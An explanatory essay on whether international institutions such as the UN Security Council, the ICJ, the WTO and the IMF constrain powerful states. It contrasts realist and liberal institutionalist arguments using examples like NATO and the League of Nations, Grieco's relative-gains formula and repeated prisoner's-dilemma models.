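# Do international institutions constrain powerful states?

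## What would it mean for an institution to constrain a powerful state?

International institutions are rules that states agree on for how they should cooperate and compete. Most well-known ones come with an organisation that has its own staff and budget, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether these rules change what the strongest states do. Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and the search for security, think they hardly do. Liberal institutionalists largely share the realist view that states are self-interested, but think institutions change what such states choose.

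Realists and liberal institutionalists both begin from anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce rules on them, rather than chaos. A person who breaks a contract can be taken to court, where bailiffs and police enforce the judge's decision, but a state that breaks a treaty faces only other states. Mearsheimer (1994), making the realist case in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, stressed that institutions are not a form of world government and that states must themselves choose to obey the rules they wrote. Liberal institutionalists agree with him on this. The two schools disagree about whether rules can matter to states such as the United States or China without a global authority to enforce them.

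Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. An institution constrains a state when it makes the state act differently from how its power and interests alone would have led it to act. Constraint is harder to observe than compliance, so people often offer evidence of compliance when they mean to show constraint.

### What the main institutions can order

Some international bodies can issue orders that legally bind states. Within the UN, only the Security Council and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) have that power, according to Harvard Law School (2024).

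The United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom are permanent members of the fifteen-member Security Council. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can order them all to cut trade, transport and diplomatic ties with an offender, and it can authorise force. It has no army of its own. Under Article 43, states are to supply troops through special agreements that each contributing state must ratify. The Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, with its exception for self-defence against armed attack, applies equally to the five permanent members.

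Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but the Charter does not require it to abstain from votes on sanctions or force, so it can veto such measures against itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia (including the Soviet Union) had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026 and the United States had blocked 95. France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since 1989.

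The International Court of Justice (ICJ), a bench of fifteen judges in The Hague, settles legal disputes between states. It cannot start a case itself, and it can hear one only if the states involved have consented. The Court lists three ways of consenting. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute. They can have signed a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Or a state can make a standing declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same, with whatever reservations it likes. Treaty clauses are especially interesting for a powerful state because it may have consented years before the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* notes that most ICJ cases involving the United States rest on such clauses.

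The Court's judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may choose to act, but any action is again subject to the veto. The Court also gives advisory opinions to UN bodies, which are generally free to follow or ignore them.

At the WTO, a government that thinks another member's tariff or subsidy breaks the rules can take the matter to a panel. Vidigal's *Remedies and Compliance* explains that a successful complainant receives no damages, only a finding that the loser must bring its measure into line. Under the WTO's dispute rules, reproduced on EUR-Lex, a loser that does not comply within a reasonable time may voluntarily offer compensation. If the two sides cannot agree on any, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to withdraw trade concessions, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.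 The retaliation may not exceed the harm caused by the measure and must stop once the loser complies. Its effect depends on the size of the winner's market, so the right to retaliate may be worth little to a small economy with a valid complaint against a very large one.

Those rules also let a losing government block a panel's ruling by appealing it. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court, no longer functions because the United States will not let other members fill its vacancies. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that they be filled, and the United States again declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the body invented rights and obligations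 that members never agreed to. It filed such an appeal itself after a panel ruled against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to the South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries.

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* sets out some general duties for every IMF member, such as not manipulating exchange rates for unfair advantage, and the IMF reviews members' policies. But the IMF has most power over governments that borrow from it. Borrowers agree to policy conditions, such as a limit on debt or a reform of their banks, and the IMF pays out most of its loans in instalments as they meet those conditions. States that do not need to borrow receive only advice, which may be gentler for powerful states. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites findings by the IMF's own evaluators that staff tend to moderate their reviews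 of larger economies.

The United States holds 16.5 per cent of the IMF's votes. The most important decisions need 85 per cent, so the other members cannot pass one without it. Changing the vote shares is one of those decisions, so the United States can block a reform that would end its veto. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that reapplying the 2010 formula would cut the US share by about 2.5 percentage points, ending its veto.

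### What would have happened otherwise

The rules of some institutions let powerful states avoid decisions against them. A permanent member of the UN Security Council breaks no procedural rule when it vetoes a resolution against itself, and a government breaks none when it blocks a WTO panel ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. States can comply fully with such rules without being constrained, so counting how often they keep or break rules cannot show whether an institution constrains them.

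A claim that an institution constrains a state is counterfactual. It compares what the state did with what it would have done, with the same power and interests, had the institution not existed. Suppose a trade agreement caps a tariff at 10 per cent. One government wanted 8 per cent all along and sets 8, so it complies, but the agreement has not changed its tariff. Another wanted 30 and sets 10 because of the rule. A third wanted 30 and, because of the agreement, sets 15, which is still a violation. Anyone who scores governments by violations would count the first as a success for the institution and the third as a failure, even though the agreement halved the third government's tariff and left the first's unchanged. An institution may also constrain a state that breaks its rules if, because of the institution, the state delays the violation by two years, limits its scale, or first pays other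 states to ignore it.

The comparison has to hold power and interests fixed. If a government leaves its neighbour alone because the neighbour has nuclear weapons, the non-aggression pact between them is not what constrains it. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, the liberal institutionalist reply to Mearsheimer, accept this standard. They claim that institutions matter "independently" only in the usual social science sense that an institution's existence still makes a difference after controlling for power and interests. They add that the size of the difference varies with the power and interests around it. Their theory is therefore consistent with an institution that has a large effect among states with much to gain from each other but could have none between two deadly enemies.

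Nobody can observe how a state would have behaved without the institution, and the available substitutes for that comparison are poor. Governments create institutions for their expected effects and shape the rules to fit the existing distribution of power, so the rules tend to match the interests of strong states from the start. States that join a treaty may also be those that already intended to comply, which researchers call a selection effect. UN News (2024) reports that states comply with ICJ rulings in most cases. That may well be true, but the Court hears only states that consented to its jurisdiction, and this compliance record does not show what they would have done without a ruling.

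Keohane and Martin concede that institutions rarely, if ever, vary while everything else stays the same. They suggest looking for periods when power shifted quickly but institutions did not change, or for regions that faced a similar shock with different institutions, though neither amounts to an experiment. Violations also make news and leave a record, while a plan that a government quietly drops because of a treaty may leave almost none, so the visible record probably understates whatever constraint exists.

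### How strong a claim?

"Institutions constrain powerful states" can mean at least three things, which simple arithmetic can distinguish. Let *B* be what leaders expect to gain from an action, *C* the losses they would face in any case, and *p* the extra losses the institution adds. Without the institution, the state acts if *B* is greater than *C*, but with it, the state acts only if *B* is greater than *C* + *p*.

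The weakest claim is that institutions add to the losses a state incurs by acting, so that *p* is above zero. Say an action brings a gain of 10 and ordinary losses of 6. If the institution adds a loss of 2, the state still goes ahead, but it nets 2 instead of 4. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a borderline case of constraint, since the state takes the same action. It still belongs on the scale because the government usually has to do things it would otherwise have skipped, such as bargaining for votes or absorbing retaliation. The same added loss of 2 would also stop an action that would otherwise have netted only 1.

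A stronger claim is that institutions make a state act against its immediate wishes on an ordinary matter. The institution adds a cost of 5, bringing the total to 11, and the government drops a tariff or gives up a fishing zone it wanted to keep. The strongest claim is that institutions constrain states even when leaders think vital interests are at stake, such as the survival of the state, its territory, or the outcome of a war. If the expected gain is 100, an extra cost of 5 would not change the decision. The institution would have to impose a far larger cost or influence the decision in some other way.

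An institution might also constrain a state without imposing a penalty. Leaders can only estimate *B* and *C*, which the arithmetic treats as given, and they often estimate them badly. Keohane and Martin put information at the centre of their theory. A government that knows little about its rivals has to plan for the worst, so an institution that reveals what they are actually doing could make a costly policy look unnecessary.

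The word "vital" also makes the strongest claim hard to test. If a state obeys a ruling about a border, a sceptic can always reply that the border cannot have mattered much. The claim is testable only if researchers judge the stakes by what leaders said and did beforehand, without looking at whether they obeyed.

Neither school sorts its predictions by these strengths, but the positions of Mearsheimer and of Keohane and Martin imply roughly the following.

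| The institution... | Realism | Liberal institutionalism |
|---|---|---|
| raises the price of an action | A little at most; the real price comes from the power of other states | Yes, where rules expose cheating and make it easier to answer in kind |
| changes a choice on an ordinary matter | Rarely; strong states shape the rules to suit themselves | Yes, where the state expects to gain from continued cooperation |
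| holds when vital interests seem at stake | No | Sometimes, where rivals still share an interest; not where their interests conflict completely |

The schools disagree most sharply about the middle row. They are closer on the bottom row than their rhetoric suggests. Mearsheimer thinks liberal institutionalism has little to offer on war and security. Keohane and Martin insist that their theory covers security too, but they deny ever claiming that institutions can prevent war regardless of the balance of power.

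Much of the disagreement depends on which thesis each side is defending at a given moment. On a single page, Mearsheimer attributes to realists both the view that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior" and the view that they matter on the margins, then concludes that their influence is minimal. One well-documented case in which a rule changed what a great power did would refute the first claim but not the last. Keohane and Martin use NATO, the Western military alliance, to press this point. Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but credits the balance of power behind it. Keohane and Martin answer that institutions work together with power, so evidence that power mattered does not rule out an effect of the institution.

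Keohane and Martin's own thesis, that institutions sometimes matter, has the opposite weakness. It is so modest that finding a weak institution hardly refutes it, as they acknowledge. That is fair as logic, but the claim has little content until someone states in advance the conditions under which institutions matter. Keohane and Martin hold that specifying these conditions sets their theory apart from realism, but near the end of the same article they admit that scholars do not adequately understand where institutions matter most or under what conditions.

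## Why do realists say that institutions only reflect power?

Realists usually trace the idea to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC an Athenian force landed on Melos, a small neutral island, and demanded its submission. In Thucydides' dialogue between the two sides, which he wrote himself, the Melians appeal to justice. The Athenians reply that justice counts only between equals, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Melos and Athens shared no institution, so the story cannot show whether one would have helped. Realists take from it the premise that an appeal to justice will not stop a power that nobody can punish.

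E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, used this premise to criticise international organisations in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). The victors of the First World War had set up the League of Nations in 1920 to keep the peace, but it had plainly failed by the time Carr was writing. He argued that the League's supporters had mistaken the interests of satisfied powers, above all Britain, for everyone's interests. States that had done well out of the last settlement naturally favoured rules against changing it by force.

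Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the argument its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his theory, states compete even if they want only to survive, because no higher authority will protect them. Some twenty years later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he examined the spread of democracy, growing economic interdependence and the changing role of institutions, and found no sign that any of them had led states to put international concerns above national interests.

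### From five assumptions to self-help

Mearsheimer derives his view of institutions from five assumptions. The international system is anarchic. Every state has some capacity to attack others. No state can be certain that another will not use that capacity, because intentions are hard to read and can change quickly. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to survive, but sometimes miscalculate because rivals hide their strength and aims.

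Mearsheimer thinks that none of the five assumptions makes states aggressive alone, but that together they do. A state has reason to fear others that could attack it, since it cannot be sure they won't. It has no police to call, and other states will help only if it suits them. A mistake could also be far worse than a bad business deal, since a state that loses a war can cease to exist. Each state therefore relies on itself, which Waltz called self-help, and treats alliances as "temporary marriages of convenience". Mearsheimer also argues that because the strongest state is the safest, states try to gain as much power over their rivals as they can.

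Many realists reject that last step. Waltz and Joseph Grieco, another American realist, think that states mostly try to preserve their position. Keohane and Martin add the counterexample of the United States, which between the world wars could reasonably have expected to become the world's strongest state but did not try. Their point about information also applies here, since states have less to fear from uncertainty when an institution shows them what their rivals are doing. Mearsheimer grants that the level of fear varies, but he thinks it never becomes trivial.

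### Strong states write the rules

In the world realists describe, states still create institutions. According to Mearsheimer, the most powerful states shape these institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. The Security Council veto and the American blocking share in the IMF are what we would expect if he is right.

He concludes that the balance of power explains war and peace, and that institutions are "merely an intervening variable". This concedes more than he seems to intend, because an intervening variable is one through which a deeper cause works. If wealth lengthens lives by paying for doctors, doctors are an intervening variable, but they still affect how long people live. To argue that institutions have no independent effect because they reflect power, a realist must also show that strong states would have reached the same result some other way. That is a counterfactual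 claim and needs its own evidence.

### Why honest partners might still refuse a deal

Realists also argue that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from a deal compared with what their rivals gain. Liberal institutionalists had concentrated on cheating, which they thought repeated dealings and monitoring could deter. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy discourages cooperation. Even if nobody can cheat, a state may turn down a profitable agreement because its partner would profit more and might later use the difference against it.

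Grieco gave a state's utility one term for its own gain and another for the gap between the two sides:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state worries about the gap between the two. Suppose a trade agreement would give state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 7. Without an agreement, both gain 0. A signs if its utility is above 0. The table shows A's utility for this agreement and three variations on it.

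| A's gain, B's gain | A ignores the gap (*k* = 0) | A is wary (*k* = 1) | A is very wary (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 4.5, 6.5 (B pays A 0.5) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 14, 17 (each gains 10 more) | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 40, 70 (both gains ten times larger) | 40 | 10 | −20 |

With *k* at 2, A rejects the original agreement even though it would gain 4 and B could not cheat. A small side payment from B is enough to get A to accept. Keohane and Martin think institutions can help in roughly this way, by revealing who gains what and evening out the gains over time. They argue that disputes over distribution make institutions more important, since states that all want an agreement may still be unable to settle on one.

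### When relative gains matter less

The political scientists Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell used formal models to try to work out when this worry fades. Keohane and Martin report Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect on cooperation when the absolute gains are large. The last two rows of the table suggest that this depends on whether the gap grows too. The gap of 3 stops mattering if both states gain 10 more, but A is as unwilling as before if the gap grows in proportion to the gains.

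Snidal's other result is that relative gains matter less when there are more states. Suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If B is the only rival, the original deal leaves A behind by 3. If there is also a state C that gains nothing, the rivals' average gain is 3.5 and A comes out ahead by 0.5. With nine states like C, the average is 0.7, and A would lose ground to most of the world by refusing the deal. Snidal also pointed out that a state with many potential partners can protect itself by forming coalitions.

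This arithmetic assumes that A fears all its rivals equally. If only B could conquer A, C's poor result does little to make A safer. In a passage that Mearsheimer quotes, Snidal accepted that relative gains can still matter when there are few states or when some are much stronger than others. Keohane and Martin therefore go too far when they say that relative gains are unlikely to matter much in "any context involving more than two states". Grieco objected that Snidal's model removed most of the gap in gains by assuming that states share them equally. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

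Powell explains where *k* might come from. He argues that states worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could profitably use it to attack them. Suppose B could use its extra 3 to seize something worth 10 from A. If B would lose only 2 by fighting, A is right to refuse the deal. If B would lose 50, A has no reason to care about the gap and can safely take its 4. In *Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1994) objected to Grieco's apparent claim that a state's utility must always include a term for relative gains. He wrote that only some models need one.

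Mearsheimer has two main replies. He thinks Powell's and Snidal's conditions are rare, since great powers have usually been few and unequal, and even the huge nuclear arsenals of the Cold War did not stop the superpowers from competing for advantage. He also calls both explanations realist, because they rely on military technology and the distribution of power, not on institutions. The second point is fair, but it does not show that institutions are unimportant. If power and technology sometimes make relative gains unimportant, realism itself implies that rules against cheating could sometimes be effective.

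Mearsheimer's evidence also doesn't fully support his theory. He cites three studies of economic relations among rich democracies in which the division of gains mattered and fear of cheating mattered little. Stephen Krasner studied international communications, Grieco studied American and European talks on trade barriers other than tariffs, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These studies count against a theory that looks only at cheating. But Mearsheimer agrees with Powell that fear for survival can hardly explain the transatlantic trade talks, and he suggests commercial or psychological motives instead. The cases therefore show that governments care about relative gains, but they don't show that anarchy is the reason.

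### The League and other evidence

For Mearsheimer, the most damaging historical evidence against institutions is the record of collective security, the principle behind the League of Nations. Under collective security, states renounce aggression and treat an attack on any one of them as an attack on all. The League had some small successes in the 1920s. It settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands, and its pressure got Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania. But it neither prevented nor stopped Greece's war with Turkey or Poland's with Russia. When France occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923, the French government threatened to leave the League if it intervened.

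The League failed all six serious tests it faced in the 1930s. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937. Bolivia and Paraguay fought the Chaco War from 1932 to 1935. Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939. The Ethiopian case best supports the realist argument. League members imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil, partly because Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany.

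Mearsheimer thinks such failures are built into collective security. States have to agree on who the aggressor is, act against their friends and fight wars in which they have no direct stake. They also have to trust that everyone else will do the same. If the others don't act, a state that has neglected its own defences may not survive. Even the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 took the United States more than six months to assemble.

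The League's record is strong evidence that an institution with no force of its own will not stop a great power bent on conquest. It is less clear evidence that institutions merely reflect power. The League also failed to stop Bolivia and Paraguay, two weak states, from fighting, partly because its members were unwilling to bear the burden of enforcing its rules against anyone. It did get states to leave Albania, among them Italy, a great power with a permanent seat on the League's Council. The record is also not direct evidence against liberal institutionalism, since Keohane and Martin themselves reject the ideal of collective security.

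Mearsheimer judges that theory by cases its own supporters chose. Keohane had studied the International Energy Agency, a club of oil-importing countries, and called its performance in the 1979 oil crisis a "fiasco", though he credited it with a minor success in 1980. Martin had studied the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain persuaded its European partners to keep sanctions on Argentina by making concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer answers that the stakes were low, that nobody feared cheating and that Britain could have struck such bargains without the Community, though less conveniently. He may be right, but if the Community made the bargain easier, it had some effect, and he does not estimate how large. He concedes that a final judgement needs more research.

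### The NATO forecast

A prediction made in advance is a better test, as Mearsheimer (1990) said in *Back to the Future* when he applied his theory to Europe after the Cold War. He argued that peace had lasted since 1945 because power was divided between two states, they were roughly equal in military strength, and both had nuclear weapons. He thought the Soviet threat held NATO together. Without it, the United States was "likely to abandon the Continent" and the alliance might "disintegrate". He also expected a united Germany to reject NATO in its existing form.

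Realists also expected European economic cooperation to suffer. American troops had reassured France that Germany could not attack it, and fear of the Soviet Union had given Western Europeans a reason not to quarrel over who gained more. In Grieco's terms, American protection had kept *k* low, and *k* would rise once that protection ended. Keohane and Martin quote another forecast from the same year, that the European Community would probably grow weaker.

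The threat did disappear when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994. The United States cut its forces in Europe heavily but did not leave, and Germany stayed in the alliance. In 1994 Mearsheimer took NATO's decision that January not to expand eastward as a bad sign for collective security in Europe. Five years later NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. It grew from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 by 2024. The European Community became the European Union and also expanded.

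Events since 2022 are a weaker test of the forecast. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, and in 2025 the allies agreed, under heavy American pressure, to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related needs by 2035. Realists can explain both by the renewed threat. Their theory has more trouble with the period from the Soviet collapse to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when NATO grew without a major enemy. Even an American withdrawal now would not confirm the forecast, because it tied withdrawal to the absence of a threat from Moscow.

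Mearsheimer was right about another part of the forecast. He expected Europe to become substantially more violent than in the previous 45 years, when by his count two small wars had killed at most 15,000 people. The wars in the former Yugoslavia and in Ukraine have each killed many times that number. But the cause was different from the one he described, since the Americans had not withdrawn from Europe. None of these wars began between members of NATO or the European Union. Those institutions may have kept the peace among their members, or the countries able to join may already have been the peaceful ones.

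### Can anything count against the thesis?

Waltz, in *NATO Expansion*, acknowledges that critics use the alliance's survival against realism. He also notes that the Soviet collapse left a single dominant power, so realists can reply that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep its influence in Europe and had the power to do so. This may well be true, but in 1990 a leading realist had concluded that the end of the Soviet threat would lead the Americans to leave. If both NATO's end and its survival would confirm realism, then realism did not predict either outcome.

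In 1994, Mearsheimer wrote that realists expect NATO either to disappear or to reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power, which rules out only a NATO that stays exactly as it was. Keohane and Martin complain that after a specific forecast failed, he replaced it with the general claim that institutions have minimal influence, which is harder to disprove. They also ask why governments put so much money and reputation into institutions if institutions do so little. Mearsheimer suggests that Americans dislike realism because it is pessimistic and offends their values. That explanation fits poorly with his own assumption that states think strategically about survival.

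The charge applies more to this way of defending realism than to realism itself. A realist could say beforehand what power alone would lead a state to do, and then count any departure that hurt the state as evidence of the institution's influence. If the United States and its allies would not have founded an alliance like NATO in 1992 had none existed, then already having a working headquarters, a joint command and a treaty in force changed what the strongest state in the world did. Realists who think they would have founded it anyway need to explain why one of their own thought in 1990 that American withdrawal was likely.

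### Needing institutions without being bound by them

Mearsheimer (2019), in *Bound to Fail*, gives institutions a larger role. He mainly argues that the liberal order the United States led after the Cold War, a network of institutions meant to spread open markets and democracy, was bound to collapse, partly because it provoked a nationalist backlash. He expects great powers to still need institutions afterwards, and predicts a realist order for running the world economy, alongside an American-led and a Chinese-led order that will help each side compete with the other over security.

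Great powers thus need institutions even for their rivalry, though he still denies that institutions can bind them. On this view, strong states follow rules that suit them and ignore or rewrite those that get in the way of a vital interest. This is easier to defend than the claim that institutions have no independent effect, but it also concedes part of the realist case. If a great power needs an order to manage its trade or hold its allies together, it risks losing some of the other members' cooperation when it breaks the rules, so the extra loss *p* that the institution adds is above zero. Realists can then claim only that *p* will never be large enough to outweigh what leaders regard as vital.

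## How could rules without an enforcer change what a strong state does?

The best-known argument that rules can bind states without an enforcer is in Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane starts from the realist assumptions that states are rational and care only about their own welfare, and tries to show that lasting cooperation is still possible. American economic dominance had declined since the 1950s, and he asked whether the trade and monetary rules the United States had sponsored could outlast it. He thought they could, partly because rules are easier to maintain than to create.

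For Keohane, states cooperate when they adjust their policies to suit each other, usually after bargaining and often under threat. A dominant state can therefore cooperate with weaker ones on terms that favour it. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which states happen to help each other by pursuing their own interests, so nobody needs rules.

### Why self-interested states miss good deals

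Keohane uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why cooperation is hard. A prosecutor questions two guilty partners separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Whatever one partner does, the other is better off confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

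Two governments that would both gain from low tariffs can face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by protecting its own industries, whether or not the other stays open, so both protect even though both would prefer that neither did. Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, argues that realists and neoliberals disagree less about how much conflict there is than about whether it is unnecessary, given that states seek security.

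The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma changes if the prisoners belong to the Mafia. Both stay silent because they expect to be murdered if they confess, though they are as selfish as before. States have no equivalent of the Mafia to punish them, but they do expect to deal with each other again, which can also give them a selfish reason to cooperate.

### What institutions add

Keohane uses an argument by the economist Ronald Coase to explain why institutions are useful. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off. If states could bargain this easily, they would hardly need institutions. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, full information and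 bargaining that takes no money or effort, and world politics has none of these. Keohane concludes that states create institutions partly to make up for what is missing.

Institutions make bargaining easier. A standing organisation gives governments a place to meet and a staff that can help them reach a deal, and general principles save them from renegotiating the same points each time. Institutions also group issues, so that a government can give way on one and gain on another. Without this, one ministry would often have to lose so that another could gain, and it would resist.

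Keohane and Martin use this point to defend the Falklands case against Mearsheimer, who thought Britain could have made its deals without the European Community. They note that outside the Community, Britain got significant support for sanctions only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, which waited until fighting had broken out. The comparison suggests that membership mattered, but Britain's European partners may have differed from other countries in other ways too.

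Reputation can also make a promise believable. Used-car buyers often cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so an honest private seller struggles to get a fair price. A dealer with a good reputation can charge more because buyers trust it. A government that keeps its agreements may likewise get deals that others cannot. Keohane and Martin left reputation off their list of mechanisms in 1995, and it is a weaker constraint on strong states, because a bad reputation does much less harm to a state when others have no alternative to dealing with it.

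Institutions can help even when no state wants to cheat. States that all want a common rule may disagree about which one, and an institution can create a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each state to expect the others to choose it. Keohane and Martin cite Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast's research on the European Court of Justice. Members of the European Community could have built a single market in several ways, and the Court made mutual recognition the prominent one. Under mutual recognition, members generally accept goods that another member allows on sale. Martin and Simmons (1998), in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, report that critics faulted this research for paying too little attention to who gained from which solution.

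Keohane and Martin think successful institutions depend heavily on reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with retaliation. Rules help by defining what counts as cheating. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, members could not make discriminatory trade deals except under specific conditions. A deal that might have caused a single quarrel without GATT therefore became a violation that justified retaliation and had consequences for many other issues. In Keohane's terms, the rules turned a one-time game between states into a repeated one.

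### When is the threat to stop cooperating enough?

Game theory gives an exact condition for when repeated interaction can sustain cooperation. Suppose two states face the prisoner's dilemma every year, with no known end. Each cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates with it again. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today. A government with a *δ* of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next year as much as 9 now. Governments have a lower *δ* if they are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon.

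A state that always cooperates receives *R* every year, which is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*)

A state that cheats receives *T* once and *P* every year afterwards, which is worth

*T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperation lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, which rearranges to

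*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

A state that cheats gains *T* − *R* once and then loses *R* − *P* every year. *P* is the state's outside option, or what it can get if cooperation ends. A state with a large home market and many other partners has a high *P*, because it loses little when one partner stops cooperating. The table uses invented payoffs of *T* = 5 and *R* = 3 to show what happens as *P* rises.

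| Outside option (*P*) | Yearly loss once cooperation ends | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation lasts | Value of cheating when *δ* = 0.9 (cooperating is worth 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | about 0.95 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 32 |

Reciprocity constrains a state less when the state has less need of its partners. A weak state with an outside option of 1 keeps the agreement even if it values next year only half as much as this year (a *δ* of 0.5). A strong state with an outside option of 2.5 needs a *δ* of at least 0.8. At 2.9 it cheats even with a *δ* of 0.9, because it would have to lose 0.1 a year for twenty years to cancel the gain of 2. At 3 or more it loses nothing when cooperation ends, so it won't keep the agreement however patient it is.

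If anything, the condition makes cooperation through institutions look easier to sustain than it is. Ending cooperation for good is the harshest punishment the partner has in this game, and real retaliation, such as the capped, temporary retaliation the WTO allows, is usually milder. More ambitious agreements may also make cheating more tempting and therefore require heavier punishment.

Still, institutions can change some of these numbers. If the partner takes two years to discover the cheating, the cheating state collects *T* twice, and *δ*² rather than *δ* must reach the threshold. The required *δ* then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 for the weak state and from 0.8 to about 0.89 for the strong state with an outside option of 2.5. Monitoring that exposes cheating within a year returns them to 0.5 and 0.8.

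Linking issues can have a larger effect. Suppose the state with an outside option of 2.9 on trade also needs its partner's help on a second issue, where its outside option is only 1. If cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, the required *δ* is (10 − 6) / (10 − 3.9), or about 0.66 instead of 0.95. Linking two issues on which the state's outside option is 2.9 would not lower the required *δ*, because the state would cheat on both at once. Reputation works in a similar way if other states also stop dealing with a cheat, but only if the cheat needs them.

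The weaker state can also offer better terms. Suppose it gives up 1 a year, which raises the strong state's payoff from cooperating to 4. The strong state with an outside option of 2.9 now needs a *δ* of only 0.48. The weaker state's payoff falls to 2, and the *δ* it needs rises to 0.75. Such concessions can sustain cooperation despite a large difference in power, but they make it less equal and give the weaker state more reason to abandon it.

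Keohane recognises that the party that needs an agreement less gets more of what it wants, and that a strong state can increase the other's need beforehand. During the Second World War and just after it, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its hold on Middle Eastern oil. Both measures made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the post-war economy, lowering Britain's *P* in the model.

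### Does this concede the realist case?

Keohane and Martin say that institutions make a significant difference "in conjunction with power realities". They claim that their theory subsumes realism because it specifies when realist predictions should hold. Mearsheimer answered his critics in *A Realist Reply*, in the same issue of *International Security*.

A realist can object that if institutions work only where power and interests allow, then power and interests explain the result. Randall Schweller makes a sharper version of this objection. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters among Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Henry Nau quotes Schweller's view that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". For Schweller, an institution either serves strong states, and can then bind weaker ones, or is independent of strong states and cannot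 bind them.

The repeated game shows why the objection fails. Suppose both states have an outside option of 1 and a *δ* of 0.8. If each expects the other to cooperate, they do so indefinitely, and each gets a total worth 15. If each expects the other to cheat, neither can gain by cooperating alone, and each gets only 5. Power and interests are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain which one occurs. An institution that leads both states to expect cooperation could make the difference. But if one state's outside option rises to 2.9, steady cooperation on the old terms fails whatever the rules are. The institution's effect therefore depends on power, but power alone does not explain it.

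Keohane and Martin concede that institutions have little influence on a state that would lose nothing by leaving, but they do not concede that institutions make no difference to a strong state that still has something to lose. How much this concession matters in practice depends on how often the strongest states would lose nothing by leaving, which cannot be determined from the theory.

Martin and Simmons point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many stable outcomes, many of which divide the gains differently. A strong state may use its power to get the outcome it prefers, then create an institution to stop challengers from undoing it. This would explain why powerful states write rules instead of improvising. It also weakens Schweller's dilemma, because a strong state may still lose by later breaking rules it created to serve its own interests.

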